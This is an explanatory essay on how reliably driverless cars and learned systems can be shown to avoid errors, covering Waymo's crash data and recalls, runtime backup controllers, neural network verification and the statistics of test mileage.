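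*Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026), an article for Skeptic, compares driverless cars with human drivers, calling the human driver "the control group." Crashes on American roads killed 39,254 people in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, or about 100 a day. Defant applies the comparison to a January 2026 crash in Southern California, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo says that, according to its own simulation, a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into the crash. If the simulation is right, the robotaxi did less harm than a human driver probably would have.

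Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of case will turn up without knowing what those cases will be. The method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds of case seen exactly once by the total number of cases seen. The result estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind not seen before. In the earlier example of a million road scenes and 10,000 one-in-a-million situations, about 3,700 of those situations would appear exactly once in the training set. Dividing by a million gives 0.37%, which matches the true share of scenes of a kind the system has never trained on. The developer can use this figure to predict how often unfamiliar situations will come up, as long as the mix of road scenes stays the same.

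### Learning on the spot

A system will encounter fewer unfamiliar situations if its training covers more of the world, so robotaxi companies collect data from millions of miles of driving and simulate dangerous weather and broken traffic equipment. But the returns diminish. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, Tech Brew reports.

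Ed Olson, who runs the driverless vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case fails because there are too many of them. Olson thinks a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has an advantage over a system built that way, because the teenager can reason through a situation the first time it comes up, despite having seen very little. A car that could do this would need far less data, and new situations would not necessarily cause errors.

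There is now good evidence that AI models can learn in unfamiliar surroundings. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that at launch people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

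After this much progress in eight months, it is hard to argue that a program must fail on anything absent from its training data.

Driving on a road is still very different from playing these games. A player can press a button to see what it does, but a car can't drive into floodwater to see how deep it is. The designers also made sure that each game had rules people could discover, and nobody does this for a flooded street. The same model's results on new tasks also differed by 30 points between the two setups because of the software around it, and a company has to choose that software before it knows what new situations the model will face.

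### Finding and repairing errors

The other way to reduce surprises is the "outer loop" of detection, data collection, retraining and revalidation that Dietterich recommends in Frueh's article. The loop can include both people who read complaints and software that flags odd sensor readings.

Repairs of this kind reduce the error rate quickly at first, because the most common faults appear soonest. Suppose one fault causes an incident every week and another causes one every ten years. A company will probably find the weekly fault within a month. It may never find the other, but that fault adds much less to the overall rate. Unforeseen errors can therefore remain possible while fewer of them happen.

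Defant adds that machines have an advantage over people in correcting errors. A driver who illegally passes a school bus may not learn from it, and other drivers learn nothing, but a properly validated software update can change the behaviour of thousands of cars at once.

### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis are a good test of this view. They drive enormous distances, their crashes are easy to count, and human drivers use the same streets. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its published comparison with human drivers looks like this:

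| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars without printing the numbers, so the ranges in the last column are calculated from its crash counts, treating the human rates as exact. The range for serious crashes is the widest because the figures imply that Waymo had only about three, while human drivers would have had about 58.

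Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers it uses police crash records and mileage data from the same counties, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Police records also miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

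The rate has also been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. Cumulative totals can hide a recent change, so it is better to look at a new period separately. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the count through March 2026 as 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By the end of June it was 841. The difference implies a reduction of roughly 83% for those three months alone, if Waymo did not change its method.

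Waymo's injury crash rate varies less from city to city than the human rate. It ranges from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is consistent with the cars having learned something general about driving and not just the streets of Phoenix.

The improvement is uneven across types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only about half. In some of those, another driver must have run into the back of a Waymo, and better software in the Waymo could prevent only some of these crashes.

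### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk, exhausted and distracted ones. This comparison is right for estimating how a city's crash rate changes when robotaxis replace average driving, but not for a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi tonight. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

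Insurance data is partial evidence against a related objection, that Waymo's cars do better simply because they are newer. Waymo (2024) describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's cars with drivers in general and with drivers of 2018 to 2021 models. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of the newer models. The reductions against drivers in general were only slightly larger, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

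Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Empty cars lower the injury rate without any better driving, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty miles may therefore have some effect, but they are very unlikely to account for most of the reduction in injury crashes.

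Other gaps are harder to close. The comparison leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. The distance driven is also too short to compare deaths on their own, since at the national rate human drivers would be involved in only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

Even with all these reservations, Waymo's cars probably have injury crashes much less often than human drivers do on surface streets in the cities Waymo has served longest. Their measured rate is one-fifth of the human rate, and only a remarkable combination of biases could explain the whole difference.

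Only Waymo can support such a claim, though. Slotkin complains that the federal order on reporting crashes doesn't make companies report the miles they drove. Tesla and Zoox also run robotaxis, but without their mileage, their crash counts are what Slotkin calls "a numerator with no denominator," and the public doesn't know their crash rates.

A crash rate also differs from an error rate because it includes crashes that no driver could have avoided. Slotkin describes the three crashes behind Waymo's figures for deaths and serious injuries, and says the Waymo was not at fault in any of them. In one, a person driving at about 98 mph in San Francisco set off a seven-car pile-up that involved an empty Waymo. The crash rate also leaves out mistakes that hurt nobody, and there were a number of those in 2025 and 2026.

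### Repairs that did not hold

When Waymo recalls its cars, it reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually corrects it with a software update. Its recalls are therefore a public record of the cycle of finding and fixing errors.

In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA later said the car passed the bus's crossing arm close to children who were getting off, turned left across the front of the bus, and then passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason. So the first step of the loop, detecting the problem, depended at least partly on video from outsiders.

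Waymo released new software on November 5. The Austin school district then complained to the company about a car that had passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required." On December 10 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which was running its own investigation. Defant acknowledges that Austin officials reported more incidents after the software update. A school district's attempt to help retrain the cars, reported by Wired in March 2026 and cited by Koopman, also failed.

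This case is awkward for the repair loop because school buses are on the road every school day, they are bright yellow, and the law about them is clear. People had detected the problem, and a school district was willing to help with data. The loop must have failed at retraining or validation, the steps a company controls most directly.

Freeway construction zones gave Waymo similar trouble:

- On June 12, 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving, as a letter from NHTSA (2026) records. Defant counts 13 incidents, with no crashes or injuries. Waymo suspended freeway driving.
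- Between October 1 and November 6, after freeway driving had resumed, at least eight more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo updated the software on November 6. A few days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports.
- On November 19 Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, and a separate one because its cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had by then banned Waymo from its freeways.

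The faults in June and November may have had different causes in the software, but they would have looked the same to a road worker behind the cones. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, also notes that software fixes have not always resolved the company's problems.

These failures don't refute the crash figures. Waymo's recall report on the school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, says that no collisions occurred and that the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. This may well be true, and it would explain how a car can repeatedly break an important rule without hurting anyone. But because such errors can occur without harm, Waymo's published figures establish the rate of harm and not the rate of error.

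Defant wants to compare robotaxis with human drivers here too, and points out that people illegally pass school buses by the thousands. The comparison is fair, but it requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered as well as how many it passed. If Waymo's cars passed 20, their error rate would be 1 in 500 if they had encountered 10,000 stopped buses, but 1 in 50 if they had encountered 1,000. Slotkin complains that this kind of denominator is missing at other companies, but Waymo also lacks one for every error except a crash.

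### New cities

Waymo had put driverless cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, and the cars kept encountering situations they had "no script to handle," according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The mileage in Waymo's safety comparison comes from only five areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

Whether the rate will hold in the other cities depends on how much they differ from those five. Atlanta's rate of 0.81 injury crashes per million miles is encouragingly close to the rates in the other four. But Atlanta has the fewest miles of the five, 8.6 million, and only about seven crashes, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. Even 1.7 is far below the city's human rate of 6.44. The Atlanta data provide almost no evidence about serious crashes. Waymo had none there, but human drivers would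 have had only about two over the same distance, and at that rate there is roughly a 15% chance of having none by luck.

San Antonio, which is not one of the five cities, is a less encouraging case. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo there drove into water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The resulting recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system as they were before the company made operational changes that same day. Phoenix gets rain too, so flooding was not an unknown hazard. But the cars were evidently not prepared for this flood, even after hundreds of millions of miles in other cities, and the problem could not be seen in their low average crash rate.

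The average error rate could still be low in a new city. If flooded roads make up a tiny part of all driving, failing on every one of them barely raises the average. A low average is somewhat reassuring to an insurer, but much less so to a passenger who has to travel during a storm.

### New software

A driver's record is useful because the driver will change little by next month. A robotaxi may have new software by then, and its record would only show how the old software drove. Waymo pools all its software versions in one comparison because splitting the miles among them would leave too few to assess each one. It relies on separate testing before release to decide whether a new version is safe.

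According to NHTSA, the recall for the school bus fault covers software from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. This suggests that the August update introduced the fault, or at least made it significant, and that the faulty software stayed in use for 11 weeks. If so, parents could not have learned of the fault from the fleet's excellent record before August.

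After an update, a company would notice an increase in common errors sooner than an increase in rare ones. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Alvarez, so at its usual rate it has about three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that number, the company would probably notice within a month or two. Serious crashes have happened about once every 90 million miles, or once every five months at the current pace. If an update doubled that rate, several newer versions would have replaced it before anyone could tell.

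Software updates can introduce errors, but they can also reduce them. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes has grown from 71%, when its cars had driven 71 million miles, to 82% now, presumably partly because of updates. A company that froze its software could establish its error rate more firmly, but that rate would very likely be higher.

### One fault in every car

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over an older software release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists the share of them with the defect as 100%. This is normal for software, because all the cars run the same program and so have the same faults.

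Predictions about large groups work best when the members fail independently. Imagine two fleets of 4,000 cars. In one, each car has its own 1% chance of a serious failure each year. The owner should expect about 40 failures a year, and in 95% of years the number will be between about 28 and 52. In the other fleet, there is a 1% chance each year that a shared fault makes every car fail. The average is again 40 failures a year, but any given year will have either none or 4,000. An observer who watched the second fleet for a decade would most likely see no failures and conclude that it never failed.

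Real fleets fall between these extremes, because a fault usually needs something to trigger it. In autumn 2026 every affected Waymo was liable to enter closed freeway lanes, but only 11 are known to have done so over about six weeks, because most weren't near a closed lane. Shared faults with scattered triggers behave much like independent errors, and a company can estimate their rate in the usual way. Estimating the rate is harder when one event triggers the fault in many cars at once, as a storm can by flooding dozens of streets in an afternoon. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many Waymos waiting at dark intersections for human help at the same time, although no one was hurt.

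Human drivers share weaknesses too. Fog, ice and New Year's Eve make many of them drive worse at the same time. But drivers vary, so one will often handle a situation that another got wrong, whereas a second Waymo with the same software is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

A low average rate of harm does not protect anyone, including the company responsible, from a rare error that is bad enough. The end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how much damage a single rule can do. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over. According to Slotkin, the car did not detect her underneath and was programmed to pull over after a collision. It drove toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is right after almost any collision, so the rule may well have lowered the fleet's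 average rate of harm. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Cruise later admitted that its report to regulators had left out the dragging, and General Motors wound the company down.

### What an insurer needs to know

Insurers routinely work with uncertain rates, and they only need an estimate that is good enough until the policy comes up for renewal. The Swiss Re study covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Waymo reports that human drivers would have produced 78 property damage claims and 26 bodily injury claims over that distance, while its cars produced about nine and two. An insurer could set a price from those figures, add a margin in case the low number of injury claims was luck, and review the price after a year.

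*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes up the harder case in which the operational design domain changes, meaning the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Credibility weighting is an old actuarial method for combining a little direct experience with a lot of indirect experience. In its simplest form, the estimated rate for a new city is

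$$\hat{r} = Z\, r_{new} + (1 - Z)\, r_{old}, \qquad Z = \frac{m}{m + k}$$

Here $r_{new}$ is the rate observed in the new city, $r_{old}$ is the rate in the cities already served, $m$ is the number of miles driven in the new city, and $k$ is a constant that sets how quickly the insurer stops relying on data from the old cities. Suppose the cars have driven 2 million miles in a new city with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 elsewhere, and $k$ is 8 million miles. Then $Z$ is 0.2 and the estimate is about 0.84 crashes per million miles. After 32 million miles, $Z$ would be 0.8 and the price would depend mostly on the new city's own record.

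The method gives a sensible number for a new city before there is any local experience. But the insurer has to choose $k$, and the right choice depends on how much cities differ from one another. The more alike they are, the more weight the old record deserves and the larger $k$ should be. The insurer can estimate how much cities differ only from those that robotaxis have already entered, and so far none of the cities in Waymo's published comparison gets appreciable snow.

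## The view that errors can be eliminated inside a bounded setting

Pappas says in Frueh's article that machine learning researchers want a model that works in every environment, while safety engineers "restrict the domain to achieve a certain safety performance." For example, a safety engineer can rule out driving a robotaxi in snow, whereas an insurer has to estimate how it will perform there. In a small enough setting, engineers may be able to prove how a system will behave, or build safeguards that keep its errors from hurting anyone.

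### One error in a billion

Pappas says 97% accuracy may satisfy machine learning researchers, but it means 30 million times as many errors as his target of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is usually measured per prediction, while aviation engineers usually count catastrophic failures per flight hour. Still, the gap is too wide for ordinary improvement to close soon. A developer who halved a 3% error rate every year would need 25 years to reach the target, and proving by road tests alone that a system had reached it would take impractically long.

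Redundancy reduces errors much less when components can fail together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that if two components fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates. Six independent detectors that each miss 3% of pedestrians would all miss the same pedestrian less than once in a billion times. But detectors watching the same street aren't independent. If thick fog blinds all six in one scene out of a million, the system fails at least 1,000 times as often as a target of one in a billion allows.

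### Choosing the domain

Engineers restrict a system by narrowing its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system that drives only on freeways, in daylight and good weather. The car could find its position by satellite, use a camera to measure the light and look for fog, and disable self-driving if any condition wasn't met.

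The committee also suggests dividing the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as merging onto an expressway or turning right across a pedestrian crossing. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it tends to favour accuracy on common cases over rare ones. With a catalogue, engineers can set the strictest error limits for the scenarios where errors would do the most harm.

### A simple program that can always stop the car

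Engineers don't have to make a learned driving program perfect if a simpler program can overrule it. Frueh reports that Dietterich recommends designs that detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup. In one such design, a learned program drives most of the time. Just before the car would leave a set of safe states, control switches to a short conventional program that engineers can prove works.

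Suppose a driverless shuttle has a sensor that detects any solid object within 40 metres. After the backup program orders a stop, half a second passes before the brakes act. They then reduce the speed by $a$ metres per second every second. From a speed of $v$, the shuttle stops within

$$d = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $a = 6$ on a dry road and $a = 2$ on packed snow, the distances are:

| Speed | Dry road | Packed snow |
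|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 13 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 26 m | 64 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 43 m | 110 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 90 m | 240 m |

On a dry road, the shuttle can drive safely at 15 m/s but not at 20 m/s. Ten times a second, the backup program compares the shuttle's stopping distance with the clear distance ahead. If the learned program's next command could leave the shuttle unable to stop in time at the next check, the backup program brakes instead.

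At each check where the shuttle has enough room to stop, the backup program brakes unless the shuttle will still have enough room at the next check. This proves that a shuttle that starts with enough room to stop never hits a stationary object, even if the learned program accelerates for a reason that nobody ever discovers.

The backup has to act early. The National Academies committee considers a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, and recommends that the car slow down and move closer for a better look. At 30 m/s on a dry road, the car needs 90 of those 100 metres to stop, so it must start braking within a third of a second.

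The guarantee also depends on every assumption behind it. Suppose the shuttle is driving at 15 m/s on packed snow and starts to brake 40 metres from a parked car. It will hit the car at almost 10 m/s. The proof is correct, but it assumes a dry road. An engineer could assume snow all year and limit the shuttle to 11 m/s, which would keep the guarantee in both conditions but make every summer trip slower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for self-driving cars, with backup systems that enforce fewer safety rules but rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

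Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out five metres ahead, or a following truck that can't stop as quickly. A simple fallback can also be the wrong action. A Cruise car was following such a fallback when it pulled over and dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

### What a proof about a neural network proves

The backup program is easy to reason about because people wrote it and it is short. A neural network contains thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so engineers need a computer to prove anything about it. A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification proves that a property $\psi$ holds for the network's output $f(x)$ on every input $x$ in a stated region $\mathcal{X}$:

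$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; \psi(f(x))$$

Verification tools look for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If a tool can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Most of the leading tools calculate limits on the numbers that each layer of the network can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds the two results. The sum is $2x_1$, so it can't exceed 2. But a crude tool that tracks each number separately calculates that both results lie between −2 and 2, and so sets the upper limit on their sum at 4.

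Engineers might need the output to stay at or below 3. It does, but this tool can't confirm that. One remedy is to cut each input's range in half and check the four combinations separately. The calculated limit is then 3 for two of the combinations and 1 for the other two, which confirms that the output never exceeds 3. But halving the ranges of 100 inputs would give about $10^{30}$ combinations. Good tools use much better ways of splitting, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 paper on the tool Reluplex with proving that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

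Guy Katz and colleagues tested their Reluplex tool on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's networks are small, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers each. They take in five numbers, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and output advice on whether and how sharply to turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that in a certain range of encounters the networks would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

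This result covers only the advice, not whether aircraft that follow it will miss each other. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which tools try to verify the network and the physics together. One test uses a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The tools proved that none would occur if the aircraft started out descending at 19.5 feet per second, and found that one could occur at 25.5 feet per second. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft was safe if the pilot used the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot used the worst of them. The domain for this system therefore has to include how pilots respond as well as how fast the aircraft is descending.

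All four tools in the competition also verified a small network that controls a car's speed. The car travels at about 30 m/s, at least 79 metres behind another car, which starts to brake gently. The tools proved that for the next five seconds the gap would stay above a safe distance of 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total. The test is easy to pass, because by the competition's equations a car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds. The proof also covers only the first five of the roughly 16 seconds the car in front would take to stop.

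### How far verification has got

The National Academies committee found that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the leading perception models. It also concluded that engineers can't feasibly scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its evidence came from a 2023 competition, so these findings may be out of date.

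*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the largest network in that competition had 138 million adjustable numbers, though its design dates from 2014. For transformers, the design behind today's language models, the competition used two image classifiers that researchers had shrunk to about 70,000 adjustable numbers each. They classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The tools had to prove that an answer would not change if every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of its range. Such a proof does not show that the answer is right, because a network can give the same wrong answer, such as calling a dog a frog, across all those changes.

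The regions are also tiny compared with real changes. Another test in the competition involved camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The National Academies committee notes that people often can't describe a change in the weather as a set of simple changes to an image. It suggests using a second model to generate, say, foggy versions of a picture and then proving something about all of them. The proof would apply to real fog only if the second model generated fog accurately.

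Network verification made some progress in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools, up from seven the year before, and a new language for stating properties that involve several networks at once. It still describes network verification as an open problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors and cut peak memory use by 34 to 39% on some simple networks, without loosening the calculated limits. This is useful, but the largest language models have thousands of times as many adjustable numbers as the largest network in the 2025 competition.

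Verification tools make mistakes too. In 2025 three of the seven gave answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, although most of these came from a tool that relies on sampling, and the winner gave none. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. A proof may therefore apply only to an idealised version of the network.

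### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from what an AI system outputs to what happens as a result. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In the shuttle example, the world model is the equation for stopping distance, the specification is that the shuttle never hits a stationary object, and the verifier is the short argument about successive checks. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same for household robots and medical diagnosis. They would accept a proven limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

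The main objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world, which may differ from the world itself, as in the case of the shuttle on packed snow. For the more ambitious uses, adequate models barely exist. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what one biological proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. How much must be modelled depends on what engineers try to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a fixed list, the proof is mostly about the machine, but proving that an entirely new sequence is harmless would require a model of the human body.

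Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in the world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ten steps a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the proof guarantees only a 96.5% chance of completing an hour's drive without failure. To guarantee less than one failure in a billion hours, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that. The true failure rate might be much lower, because a wrong model needn't cause an accident, but the proof wouldn't show it.

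Proponents also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because an engineer who has to write down "dry road" may think of adding a sensor for ice. But tests on real roads include ice, glare and pedestrians even if nobody thought to model them.

Their argument about powerful AI is weaker. They say that if a system could seriously endanger humanity by carrying out complicated plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But finding one route to a goal doesn't require a model accurate enough to rule out every route to harm, which a safety proof must do.

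Bridges are better evidence for this view. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. Bridge engineers also use approximate models, and compensate with wide safety margins. Still, 0.4% a decade is about 46 failures per billion hours, even for structures that stay in one place.

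Models of people can also have margins. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of pedestrian behaviour and proving safety for all of it, instead of predicting what a pedestrian will do. This makes the model much more believable, but if it allows for anyone on the pavement stepping out at any moment, the shuttle can only drive through town very slowly.

### Whether cheaper proofs help

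AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of major theorems, and the same ability can make proofs about machines take less work. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write certificates, and conventional software checks them. A certificate is a piece of mathematics that makes a proof easy to check, such as a formula that separates the states a car can reach from the states in which it crashes. The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects faulty certificates.

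Making proofs easier to produce partly answers the objection. An engineer who can produce only one proof might assume a dry road, but with a thousand proofs the same engineer could cover many combinations of friction, load and brake wear. The assumptions would then be weaker and more likely to be true. But someone still has to measure how slippery a particular road gets in January, because no proof can establish that.

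Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't settle what to prove. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes what they call a toy example, in which an automated method took a network trained to add numbers, extracted its algorithm as ordinary code and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. This proof was possible because everyone agrees on what addition is, but the National Academies committee says it isn't clear how anyone would formally specify that an image contains a car.

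Some true claims about large networks may also have no short proof. If a network behaves well for a billion unrelated reasons, an AI mathematician would have to go through all of them. So proofs that are easier to produce will probably help more with conventional code, like the shuttle's backup program, than with the networks that such code supervises.

### Staying inside the boundary

A boundary lets engineers give a guarantee without listing everything that might go wrong with the learned program. They only need to know whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold, which requires the system either to stay inside its domain or to detect when it leaves.

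Detecting when a system has left its domain is difficult if the checker is itself a learned program, because the checker will also make errors. Even rare undetected departures from the domain can push the failure rate far above one in a billion, however good the proof is.

New situations also arise inside the domain. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes on freeways where the company had chosen to operate. The National Academies committee concludes that developers must assume their training data varied in every important way that new situations will. It also concludes that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

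The assumption is safest where something other than the learned system enforces the boundary. A factory can put its robot behind a fence and fit a switch that cuts the power when the gate opens, and the switch doesn't have to recognise a person. Public roads have no such fence, so a company that can't make its cars safe in some part of the domain has to stop operating there. Waymo did this in June 2026 when it stopped driving on freeways, which prevented further errors there until its cars returned.

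## What preset test scenarios can and cannot show

Nobody can check before release that the training data varied in every way that matters, but a company can test its system. It usually does so with preset test scenarios, which are situations that people or software choose or generate in advance. A failed test proves that the system can fail, but a passed test proves only that it handled one situation once. How much a thousand passes prove depends on where the situations came from.

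### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws $n$ cases at random from the situations a system will meet in use, and the system passes all of them. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

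$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, after 1,000 passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. After a million, it is about three in a million. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the clean record alone can't show that.

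A preset list usually fails to meet both conditions. If engineers wrote the 1,000 scenarios themselves, a perfect score doesn't limit the failure rate on the road to 0.3%, because the situations a car meets on the road don't come from that list. And if the list consists of ten scenarios with 100 small variations of each, a car that passes one variation will probably pass the other 99, so the tester learns little more than ten tests would show.

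### How far a car would have to drive

Driving on real roads comes closer to random sampling, but establishing a low failure rate this way takes a very long time. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how long it would take for driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

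That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths at all. If some occur, the tester has to estimate the rate from their number, and a count of rare events typically varies by about its own square root. Pinning the rate down to within 20% takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give these distances:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
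|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (if none occur) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed every figure in the injury and crash columns but fall short of every figure in the death column. Waymo drove most of those miles after putting its cars into service, so that mileage could not have informed the decision to release the cars.

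The death rate for human drivers also changes during a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a fleet took decades to show that it was as safe as the drivers of 2013, it might by then be less safe than human drivers at that time.

### One failure in a billion hours

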